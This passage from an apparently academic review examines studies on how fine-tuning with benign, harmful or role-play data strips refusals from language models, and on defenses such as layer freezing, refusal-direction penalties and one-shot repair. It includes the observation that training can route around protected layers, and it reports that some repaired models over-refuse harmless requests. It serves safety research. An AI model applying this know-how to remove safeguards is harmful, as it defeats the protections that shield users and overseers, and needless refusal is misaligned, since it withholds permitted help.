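He and colleagues used this idea to rank the examples in Alpaca. Examples ranked higher if their gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 66.5% of the time after fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples, 13.0% after 100 random ones and 3.8% after the 100 lowest-ranked ones. Fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave a similar rate to the highest-ranked ones, 65.8%. Examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also led to more harmful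 answers than random ones in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, so the effect was not limited to one model.

Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or math problems. To test format directly, He's team rewrote the answers in a random sample as lists, and the fine-tuned model's share of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good evidence for the mechanism account, because the requests were the same and a list changes how the answer begins but hardly suggests an assistant with fewer scruples. In the harm-trained model that Leong's team examined, the first token that training boosted most was also "1".

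*When Safety Routing Breaks*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, disputes that similarity to harmful data is the main reason harmless data weaken refusals. It reports comparable damage from high-similarity, random and low-similarity examples, but it gives figures only for the last two, and these differ more than "comparable" suggests. Fine-tuning the standard chat model on 100 random Alpaca examples led to 76.2% unsafe answers, compared with 52.7% for 100 low-similarity examples. For a version with additional safety training on 256 examples, the figures were 83.0% and 54.2%. A second method of ranking examples gave smaller differences, and in one of three comparisons its supposedly safer examples did more damage than random ones.

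The low-similarity examples still did a lot of damage, which seems to contradict He's 3.8%. The ranking method may partly explain this. The 2026 study describes ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful answers. He and colleagues had also tried this, but it did not work, because the lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones. The ranking became reliable only when it also took refusals into account. The table compares the percentages of unsafe answers for Alpaca.

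| Model and ranking method | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, similarity to harmful answers only | 46.6 | 13.0 | 53.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful answers and refusals | 66.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity to harmful answers only | not given | 76.2 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, shift toward compliance | 63.8 | 36.8 | 1.5 |

The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ranked examples by how far the training answer lies along their compliance direction, relative to the model's own tendency. Each run used 1,000 examples. The model gave 12.8% unsafe answers before fine-tuning, and fewer after fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples. Some of this benefit may come from the small number of refusals in Alpaca, which a ranking by compliance would tend to put at the bottom.

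Training settings are another likely reason for the disagreement. The 2026 study trained all the weights, and training on 100 random examples lowered the standard model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Updates that cause this much general damage may weaken refusals almost regardless of the data. When the study used LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, only 2.4% of the standard model's answers were unsafe, fewer than before fine-tuning.

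*When Safety Routing Breaks* is still right that the damage doesn't depend on a few unusual examples. Zhang's team ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples, removed the worst 20% and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The removal roughly halved the share of unsafe answers, from 61.8% to 32.5%, but the original model's share was only 11.0%. With Dolly, the share fell from 80.5% to 47.0%. The choice of examples strongly affects the amount of damage, but most ordinary instruction data can cause some.

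### What the damaging examples have in common

Filters that look for harmful content help little here. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the 939,343 training examples in Tulu 3, a popular collection, choosing those whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They trained three small models on the rest, then tested them with harmful requests plus added text that a search procedure had optimized to prevent a refusal. The attack succeeded against their Qwen model in 37% of cases, compared with 47.7% after training on all of Tulu 3. When a language model instead chose the 20% to remove by judging how safe the text looked, the rate was 47.3%. Their Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

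This test is harder than asking a harmful question directly, so its percentages are not comparable with the others in this section. Reddy and colleagues' results do show that the method can work on large datasets, and that a very small model (0.6 billion weights) can select the examples for models from other families.

The studies differ on which examples are damaging. He's team identified lists and math problems, while Zhang's team identified open-ended questions with longer answers. Reddy's team used a method that more often removed direct, simple examples, such as short programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, and tended to keep more elaborate mathematical reasoning. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call the pattern "suggestive rather than established". Differences in datasets and models may explain some of the disagreement.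 It is also possible that no kind of text is damaging in itself, and that the effect depends on how an example differs from what the model would have done anyway.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Safety Offset Learning*. They found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Such training teaches the model nothing false about harm, and it could directly weaken the inclination to refuse that Cao's team measured at the template's last token. It could also suggest to the model that it is a more lenient assistant, so the finding does not rule out a change of character. But aligned models seldom refuse everyday questions like those in Alpaca and Dolly, so this effect can explain only a small part of the damage from those datasets. Changes in how answers begin are a more plausible cause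 of the rest.

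## Locating the damage by layer, and what protecting those layers shows

The probes that Cao's team used show that the refusal signal is weaker after benign fine-tuning, but they don't show which change in the network stops the refusals. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 looked for that change by copying internal states from an aligned model into a fine-tuned one. In versions of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, one study points to the last layer as the place where refusals come back, and the other points to the middle of the network.

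### Lost refusals after 25 weight updates

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of two chat models on 100 Alpaca examples, making five passes in batches of 20, for a total of 25 weight updates. For each model, they started from the standard version and from two versions with additional safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The table shows the percentage of the 330 requests from the 2023 experiments that received unsafe answers.

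| Additional safety training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 → 75.4 | 7.3 → 63.6 |
| 256 examples | 0 → 85.7 | 0 → 72.4 |
| About 10,000 examples | 0 → 59.6 | 0 → 67.5 |

Additional safety training made the models safer before fine-tuning, but only the larger amount limited the damage afterwards, and only in Llama.

Guo's team also compared refusals with another trained ability, which the 2023 experiments had not done. They trained Llama on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and then on the 100 Alpaca examples. The Alpaca training reduced its SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the loss of refusals. However, the standard model already answered 92.6% of these questions correctly, so the SciQ training had taught it nothing measurable. The experiment therefore compares refusals with knowledge from pretraining, not with other habits from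 post-training.

### How sensitive refusals are to small changes

To find out where refusals are fragile, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher sharpness, which describes how strongly a small change in a block of weights can affect them. For each harmful request i, paired with a refusal, gᵢ is the gradient of the refusal's log probability with respect to the weights in that block. The sharpness is

λ = max (1/N) Σ (gᵢ · v)²,

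where N is the number of requests and the maximum is over all directions v of length 1. It is the average squared effect of a small step in the worst possible direction. Suppose two requests have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). A step along (1, 0) gives (9 + 9) / 2 = 9, a step along (0, 1) gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and no other direction gives more than 9, so the sharpness is 9.

The largest change was in the last MLP module's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. In the Llama version with the most safety training, fine-tuning on Alpaca increased the sharpness of this matrix 11.2-fold, while sharpness in the middle layers continued to fall. In the model trained on SciQ, sharpness measured on SciQ answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. Guo's team conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns recognized harm into a refusal.

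The size of the increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient of a refusal grows as the refusal becomes less likely. For the logit of the correct next token, the gradient is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient grows 50-fold and its square 2,500-fold. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have a higher sharpness for refusals, wherever the damage is. A model that still answers most science questions will not show such an increase for SciQ. The location of the increase is more informative, because the larger gradient doesn't by itself explain why the increase appeared only in the last layers.

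Guo and colleagues also tried an optimizer that steers training away from sharp regions. In the versions with the most safety training, it reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 42.1% for Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% for Qwen. This partial protection fits their explanation, but the optimizer may also have helped by changing the models less.

### Copying states into the last layer

Leong's team had used the logit lens on single modules. Guo's team used it on the whole residual stream at the template's last token, as though the network ended after a given layer. At each layer, they computed the margin

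m = highest logit of a refusal word − highest logit of a compliance word.

In the aligned model, the margin became positive near the output. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Some of the refusal signal therefore survives, but a stronger compliance signal outweighs it. Leong's team found a similar pattern after identity-shifting, where refusal words kept most of their support but a new opening overtook them. The result is also compatible with the weaker signal Cao's team measured, since a signal can be both weakened and outweighed.

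The logit lens only observes, so Guo and colleagues then used activation patching. They replaced the fine-tuned model's state at the template's last token with the aligned model's state from the same layer and calculated

effect = (m_patched − m_tuned) / (m_aligned − m_tuned).

If the margin is −4 in the fine-tuned model, 4 in the aligned model and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The effect grew with depth, and patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. Patching in the opposite direction made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo's team take these results as evidence that the last layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

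But a patch at the last layer will restore the aligned model's choice of first word almost perfectly wherever the damage is, because only a normalization step and the conversion to logits follow that layer. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative. Either the later layers had changed enough to undo part of the repair, or they drew on damaged activations from earlier, unpatched tokens.

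### A sudden recovery halfway through the network

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the states of all tokens. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and replaced one layer's output at every token of the request and each new token of the answer. They then counted how many answers were coherent refusals, instead of measuring a margin. Their six models, from four families, had been fine-tuned with LoRA on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

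In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusals recovered sharply between layers 12 and 15 of 32. Patching in the aligned model's state at layer 12 raised the refusal rate to at most 5%, while patching at layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%, compared with 92% to 96% for the aligned model. Patching in the aligned model's state for a harmless request had almost no effect, so the patch had to carry information about harm or refusal, not just activity from an undamaged model.

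Lee's team define the transition depth as the first measured layer where a patch restores at least half as many refusals as a patch at the last layer. After training on 100 examples, the transition was about halfway through the network in four models, 65% of the way through in Qwen2.5-14B and 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. Repeated training runs gave similar depths. The transition came earlier with less training data. In Llama, it was 38% of the way through after five examples and 53% after 100.

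Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above the transition, but they still produced refusals when they received an undamaged state. The changes to these layers were therefore not enough to stop refusals, unlike in the Alpaca experiment.

Weng's team found that base models can already separate harmful from harmless requests, and Lee and colleagues measured how much safety training adds. Probes reached an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions. A classifier that used only which words a request contained reached 0.834 to 0.846. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining, and vocabulary alone accounts for some of it.

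A fine-tuned model that still separates harmful from harmless requests has kept what it learned in pretraining. But it may have lost much of what safety training added, because a model without safety training would do almost as well on the same test.

### Freezing the layers up to the transition

If refusals reside in the layers up to the transition, keeping those layers unchanged during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Lee's team therefore froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers and trained only the rest. As a control, they froze the last 18 layers instead. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama refused, with the range over three runs.

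| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers up to the transition frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Freezing worked when there was little harmful data, and the control shows that the choice of layers mattered. Freezing could protect a company whose training data accidentally contain a few harmful examples. But with 100 harmful examples, refusals fell to 3% or less in all six models. Training all the weights outside the frozen layers, instead of using LoRA, gave the same result in Llama. In four other models, Lee and colleagues froze the layers an earlier study identified as safety layers. These models refused at most 19% of requests, about as many as when other layers were frozen.

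When Lee's team froze Llama's first 18 layers, the damage moved to later layers, and the model recovered only when patched at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. When they froze only the first six layers, layer 15 could still change, and the transition stayed there. Their experiments suggest that someone who knows which part of a model a defense protects can often remove refusals by changing another part.

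Up to the first word of the answer, the first 18 layers of the frozen Llama model computed exactly the same states as in the aligned model. Any refusal signal in those layers was therefore intact, and later layers overrode it, as the gating account requires. The override came from training on harmful answers, so it does not show that a character was responsible. When every layer was free to change, Llama lost its refusals in a different way.

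Freezing also changed the answers that were not refusals. Llama Guard rated 30% of all answers from the six frozen models as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, compared with 7% without freezing. Two-thirds of these answers from the frozen models included a legal or ethical warning. One model repeated the request and then called it illegal and unethical. An agent without scruples would have little reason to add this, so some disapproval can survive the loss of the usual refusal. This fits the mechanism account better than a complete change of character, but the warnings appeared in only about a fifth of the frozen models' answers, and all of these models were trained on harmful data.

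Lee and colleagues tested freezing only with data that were at least partly harmful, so their results don't show whether it protects refusals from benign data. The earlier study that proposed freezing used ordinary instruction data and found that it largely preserved refusals.

### Where a behavior can be restored and where it resides

Research on factual knowledge had already distinguished locating something in a network from controlling it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion weights, recalled correctly. To locate a fact, they disrupted the model's representation of its subject, such as the name of a city, then copied the original states back in, one group of layers at a time. The layers where this best recovered the right answer seemed to hold the fact. The researchers then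 rewrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer.

Edits were no more successful in the layers where a search suggested the fact was stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The search result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. With the main editing method, success averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last. A later layer can override what an earlier one contributed, so an edit can change an answer without altering the layer where the fact is retrieved.

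The same reasoning explains how patching halfway through the network can restore refusals even when freezing the lower layers fails to preserve them. Suppose a model refuses when a score is above zero, and the lower half of its layers adds 6 to the score while the upper half adds 2. Fine-tuning changes these contributions to −6 and 1, so the total is −5 and the model complies. Copying the aligned model's halfway state into the fine-tuned model brings the total to 6 + 1 = 7, and the refusal returns. If training starts again from the aligned model with the lower half frozen, that half still adds 6, but training can push the upper half's contribution to −9. The total is then −3, and the model complies.

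In this example, patching correctly finds where the first training run caused damage, but the refusal depends on the whole network, and training can change any part that isn't frozen. A successful patch shows that the copied state contains enough for the remaining layers to produce a refusal. To show that refusals reside in particular layers, we would also need to show that changes elsewhere cannot remove them, but here training removed them even with those layers frozen.

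The two patching studies also differ in ways that could produce different depths without any disagreement about the models.

| | *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 Alpaca examples | 100 harmful examples |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA on the attention modules |
| States copied | Template's last token only | Every token, including the answer |
| Result measured | Margin for the first word | Share of full answers that refuse |
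| Depth reported | Where the effect is largest | Where it reaches half its maximum |
| Result in Llama-3.1-8B | Last of 32 layers | Layers 15 to 17 of 32 |

The last difference in method may matter most. Guo's team present the last-layer patch as their main result, while Lee's team use it only as an upper limit. A margin can also rise gradually while behavior changes suddenly. If patching deeper raises the margin from −4 to 4, the preferred first word switches when the margin passes zero, halfway through the rise. Counting refusals would then give a much earlier depth than looking for the largest margin.

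Copying only one token should also move the recovery to later layers, because after a patch in the middle of the network, later attention modules can still read damaged information from the rest of the request. Finally, the two kinds of training may cause damage in different places. Lee and colleagues trained only attention modules in these runs, so their training could not have changed the weights of the last MLP module, where Guo and colleagues found the largest increase in sharpness.

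The results at these two depths therefore don't identify a safety layer. Cao's team found that after benign fine-tuning, the signal was already weaker halfway through the network in most of their models, so it is unlikely that the last layer alone explains the damage. But the mechanism account doesn't depend on a single layer, because a mechanism could be narrow in using few directions in the residual stream, even if many layers contribute to them.

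### Restoring or protecting directions instead of layers

The mechanism account predicts that restoring the refusal direction should bring refusals back. Lee's team tried this in models fine-tuned on harmful examples. In Llama, adding the aligned model's refusal direction back into the residual stream raised refusals to 37% at best, compared with 92% in the aligned model. In Qwen, one version of the repair raised refusals to 98% but did not restore the model's ability to refuse selectively. The repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, while the aligned model had refused none of them.

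They also tested whether a single direction could account for the effect of a full patch. For each request, they took the difference between the aligned and the fine-tuned state, found the one direction that captured most of these differences, and copied only that component. In OLMo-2-13B, this restored 82% to 100% of refusals, nearly as much as copying the whole state. In Llama, it restored 0% to 35%, while copying the whole state restored at least 90%. Fine-tuning had therefore removed something close to a single direction in OLMo but not in Llama. These results suggest that the mechanism is narrower in some models than in others, but they come from only four fine-tuned models.

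Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions during training. They leave the original weights unchanged and train small modules that edit the residual stream. The training error includes a penalty proportional to

‖Pδ‖²,

where δ is an edit and P projects it onto the space spanned by the refusal directions. Edits perpendicular to these directions carry no penalty, so the model can still learn freely in every other direction.

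After training on ten harmful examples, harmful compliance was 3% or less in the protected Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B models, compared with about 70% after ordinary LoRA. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 67% with the protection, instead of 76%. The safety scores also conflict. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that the protected models refused at least 97% of requests, yet 21% to 35% of their answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Ten examples are also a mild test, because freezing Llama's lower layers protected it from that many too. The method would be stronger evidence that these directions matter if it still worked with 100 examples, where freezing failed.

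### What easy repair shows

Retraining on a few refusals is much more effective than adding a direction back. In both models that Guo's team studied, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General abilities mostly stayed the same, although one Llama version lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

A single example can be enough to repair a damaged model. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) searched a set of 256 refusals for the most useful one and trained damaged models on it ten times. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models fulfilled before and after this repair.

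| Earlier fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Identity-shifting | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Explicitly harmful | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Samsum (summaries) | 30.9 → 0.0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |

The repair worked about equally well after all three kinds of fine-tuning, although Leong's team had found clear internal differences between identity-shifted and harm-trained models. The ease of repair is therefore weak evidence of what the training had damaged. The repaired models were also safer than the originals, which suggests that the example did more than reverse the damage. It may have made them more likely to refuse in general. Scores on summaries and math problems would not show this, because such tasks rarely resemble harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues corrected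 a model by adding the strongest components of a safety example's gradient directly to its weights, and found that too large a correction made it reject many harmless requests.

Making a fine-tuned model begin its answer with an apology can undo some of the damage without further training. When Guo's team did this with Llama, unsafe answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 additional safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Because an apology adds no knowledge about safety, they infer that the model's safety-related representations survived.

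This does not follow, because refusal openings also work on base models, which have no safety training that could survive. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, even the least effective refusal opening left only 24% of the unsafe answers in the base Llama-2-7B and 17% in the base Gemma-7B, while the apology left 41% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples. The recovery may therefore reflect only what pretraining teaches about how people continue after an apology. More of the safety training might have survived in the version with 10,000 safety examples, which did much better, but a base model with the right opening did just as well.

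Retraining on one refusal raises the same problem. Since base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, a single example might create a new connection between recognized harm and refusal instead of repairing the old one. Giving the same example to a chat model that never had safety training would test this. If that model also began to refuse harmful requests of every kind, easy repair would not be evidence that any safety training had survived.

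Every account except forgetting can explain why so little data is enough. Under the mechanism account, training on one refusal strengthens a push that all refusals share. Supporting this, Zhang and colleagues found that the weight changes favored by training on a single general refusal largely overlapped with those favored by training on all 256, with a similarity of 0.75 to 0.94. The overlap could partly reflect the similar wording of refusals. Under the gating account, the refusal signal remains, so training needs only to weaken whatever blocks it. Under the character account, one refusal can suggest an assistant with limits, as the safety examples of 2023 may have done.

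The accounts differ on what else should return with the refusals. If an identity-shifted model also dropped its new name and vow of obedience, the old assistant would seem to have returned. If it refused but still introduced itself as an obedient agent, it would seem to have regained only a refusal mechanism. Zhang's team judged the repaired models only by their harmful answers, so the question remains open, as it did for the protected models of 2023.

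## Fine-tuning on fictional characters, and whether lost refusals depend on the prompt

Identity-shifting data both give a model a new name and train it to promise obedience, so if it stops refusing harmful requests, we can't tell which change caused it. Role-play data separate the two, because most fictional characters make no such promise. If refusals belong to the assistant character, training the model to play a different character should weaken them, and by how much should depend on the character.

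### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters from RoleBench, a collection of general and biographical questions with answers in each character's voice. The original model refused 98.46% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and the fine-tuned versions refused 74.78% on average.

For ten of the characters, the team also trained two other models and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of requests refused.

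| Model | Before | After training all weights | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 85.7 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the more villainous a character is, the more refusals the model loses. However, they did not score villainy or report a correlation coefficient. They sorted characters by hand into positive, negative and hard to classify, then picked the ten at random, with four from each of the first two groups and two from the third. They concede that some of these judgments may be wrong. Dr. Frank-N-Furter from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* counts as negative, although their description says he blurs the line between good and evil.

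The paper gives refusal rates for four of the ten characters. The version trained on Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained on Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The versions trained on admirable characters refused much more often, with rates of 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. Zhao's team don't state which requests these rates cover. Since the original model refused between 91.4% and 98.5% depending on the test, Queen Catherine's version lost at most a few points and possibly nothing. Given the reported averages, the other six characters, including two more negative ones, must have averaged between 74% and 85%. The gap between negative and admirable characters is therefore probably smaller than these four suggest.

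The measure may also exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. When asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach, the Gaston version replied with laughter and a boast about Gaston's own drinking. The answer is disturbing but gives no help with a poisoning. A character who jokes and brags will fail such a test more often than a physicist, even if neither gives useful instructions.

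### What the villains show

The 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is too large to be chance, since repeated runs in the study by Cao and colleagues differed by at most 26 points. The character account explains the gap easily, because a murderer has fewer scruples than a conscientious queen. A compliant persona can suppress refusals, as Zhong and Li showed by steering, but villains are not especially compliant, and Gaston, for example, has no obvious reason to help a stranger.

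The mechanism account explains the average loss better. If any training on direct answers weakens refusals, fine-tuning on most characters should make the model refuse less often, whatever the characters' morals.

Separating the two effects would have required a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of data in no character's voice. RoleBench includes plain answers to its general questions, so this would have taken little extra work. If plain answers had also reduced refusals to about 75%, the average character would have added nothing to the loss, and Hawking and Queen Catherine would even have protected against some of it. If refusals had stayed at 95% with plain answers, adopting almost any character would seem to be harmful.

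Other studies suggest that training on plain data can do at least as much damage. In the LoRA runs by Cao's team, even the nine instruction-style runs that fell short of the team's threshold for weakened refusals raised harmful compliance by 2 to 10 points. None of the 63 instruction-style runs on the team's seven main models left it unchanged. Training on 100 plain Alpaca examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks* did far more damage. But these studies used different training settings and judges, so they can't replace the missing control.

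The villains' data may also have been harder to learn. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares training on human-written answers to Alpaca and Dolly questions with training on the model's own answers to them. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, which suggests that the loss depends on how unfamiliar the content is to the model. A villain's voice is probably less familiar than a physicist's, since *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains. Freddy Krueger's lines may therefore have caused larger changes to the weights. Fine-tuning on villains and heroes whose lines were equally unlikely under the original model would test this.

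### Keeping the role and the refusals

Zhao and colleagues also developed a defense, and its results bear on whether a role and refusals can coexist. They gave the original model two system prompts. One described the character, and the other added instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For a question x, they flagged a training answer y as risky if

log [p_unsafe(y | x) / p_orig(y | x)] > log [p_role(y | x) / p_orig(y | x)],

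where p_orig is its probability without a system prompt. Because p_orig appears on both sides, the condition is simply p_unsafe > p_role. An answer with a probability of 0.03 under the unsafe prompt and 0.02 under the role prompt would be flagged.

The method flagged 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's data and 41.3% of Gaston's, but only 27.2% of Queen Catherine's and 19.7% of Hawking's. This is weak evidence that the villains' answers were dangerous, because the unsafe prompt also includes an instruction to be rude, and Gaston's flagged answers were mostly his more abrasive ones.

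During training, a penalty then kept the model's predictions on the flagged answers close to the original ones. Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench was 92.5%, compared with 76.4% after ordinary role-play training, and the model imitated its characters equally well. With LoRA, the refusal rate reached 97.6%, but imitation was slightly worse. The protected Gaston still spoke with a swagger but warned that bleach was extremely dangerous. A model can learn a character's voice and keep nearly all its refusals. However, the role-play score measures only how closely the wording matches reference answers, so the protected model may have learned Gaston's way of talking but not his values.

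The choice of examples explains only part of the success, because applying the penalty to the same number of random examples raised refusals to 87.3%. Much of the damage thus seems to come from moving away from the original model in general, as the mechanism account would predict.

### Training in a character who would refuse

In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on a good character strengthens refusals, as would be expected if a bad character can weaken them. They had a language model invent a kind, honest and capable person, then answer personality and values questionnaires as that person. To make the data less like a questionnaire, they added everyday situations that revealed the same traits, such as meeting the neighbors after a move. The dataset also contained 240 refusals of harmful requests, written in the character's voice.

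The comparison dataset had almost exactly the same number of tokens, but paired the same 240 requests with ordinary refusals and filled the rest with general conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The first three columns average five tests, some of which use prompts designed to get around refusals. The last two columns average three sets of direct requests, with each answer forced to begin by agreeing to help.

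| Model | Before | Ordinary data | Safe role | Ordinary data, forced opening | Safe role, forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 55.6 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B base | 73.6 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 65.8 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| LRC-4B base | 37.2 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B chat | 24.1 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
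| Qwen3-4B chat | 7.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

In the base models, the safe role helped most when the answer began badly. It also caused fewer needless refusals. The Llama version fully answered 54% of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, compared with 30% after ordinary training. Both results fit the idea that the model had learned someone's principles instead of a stock phrase. But in the two chat models, which are the most like those that lose refusals in fine-tuning, the role gave less protection than ordinary data on the standard tests.

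The comparison favors the role data because about 91% of the ordinary dataset consisted of helpful conversations, the kind of data that weakens refusals in aligned models. The role data may have helped partly because it weakened refusals less. The refusals written in character also more often explained what was wrong with the request. Combining the role data with the ordinary refusals would show whether the character matters.

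Pang's team did try to measure character. They gave the models a different personality questionnaire with five possible answers per question and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each answer. H is 0 if the model always picks the same answer and highest if all five are equally likely. It fell from 1.13 to 0.65 in Llama, which suggests a more settled character. In Gemma, it barely moved, from 1.04 to 1.00, although Gemma became the safest of the base models on the standard tests. A firmer personality was evidently not necessary for the improvement. The team did not report the entropy after ordinary training, so even Llama's change may not be specific to the role.

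Putting the role description in LRC-4B's system prompt, without training, reduced unsafe answers only from 37.2% to 33.0%. But ordinary training also did better than the prompt, so the 240 refusals probably explain much of training's advantage. Roles set by a prompt can also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with assigned personas at first followed more harmful requests than usual, then moved back toward their normal behavior as the conversation continued.

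In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) tested more directly whether identity makes safety training work better. Zhang fine-tuned three chat models on 130 examples, 100 of them refusals, and varied how a teacher model had written the answers. The original models refused an average of 56.0% of 320 harmful requests. Training on answers based on plain rules raised this to 59.4%, and presenting the same rules as the assistant's faith raised it to 62.7%. Replacing 20 harmless examples with reflections on the assistant's nature lowered the rate to 60.4%. The best version used no identity language and reached 75.1%.

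Talk about identity is therefore not what makes safety training effective, at least in small models trained on little data. This is consistent with the character account, because a firm refusal may reveal more about a character than a speech about its beliefs. The best version was also more direct than the others, which may explain the gain. Zhang argues that unchanged scores on knowledge tests rule out excessive refusals, but multiple-choice science questions are unlikely to trigger them.

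### Training with one prompt and testing with another

The character account also predicts that cues for the old assistant will bring refusals back. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's math problems for six passes with a minimal chat prompt, Alpaca's instruction text, or Llama-2's safety prompt. They then tested every version with every prompt on 400 harmful requests of the kinds that fine-tuned models most often fulfill. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the highest harmfulness score.

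| Prompt in training | Minimal prompt in test | Alpaca prompt in test | Safety prompt in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | 8.1 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 18.9 | 18.1 |

In each column, the most harmful model is the one trained with that column's prompt. But changing the prompt doesn't always make a model less harmful. The model trained with the minimal prompt was more harmful when tested with the Alpaca prompt, because that prompt made every version more harmful.

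Lyu and colleagues recommend training without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. This also worked for GPT-3.5, which gave harmful answers to 4.5% of the requests when the safety prompt was used only in the test and 27.0% when it was used in training too. For Llama-2 trained on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions, the figures were 2.5% and 21.5%. But when tested with the Alpaca prompt, all three OpenOrca versions gave harmful answers to between 42% and 46% of the requests, whichever prompt they had been trained with, so some of the damage didn't depend on the training prompt.

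The safety prompt describes a respectful and honest assistant, so its success seems to support the character account. But the prompt also tells the model to be safe, and the recovery might come simply from following that instruction. Arditi's team had found that Llama-2's system prompt can produce refusals even without the refusal direction.

The results of training with the safety prompt are harder to explain as a change of character. Math answers from an assistant described as safe and honest should not suggest a worse character, yet training on them made the safety prompt much less effective. Other safety prompts also lost some of their effect. These prompts may have stopped making the model more cautious because it learned that a direct answer follows them.

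The form of the request can have a similar effect. Lyu's team wrote 100 requests that begin like a school math problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the minimal prompt, training on GSM8K raised the rate of harmful answers to these requests from 4% to 22%, although the same model gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of AdvBench. Adding 2,483 ordinary safety examples to the training data lowered the rate only to 14%. A math problem doesn't suggest an unscrupulous character, so a habit of answering such problems is the simpler explanation.

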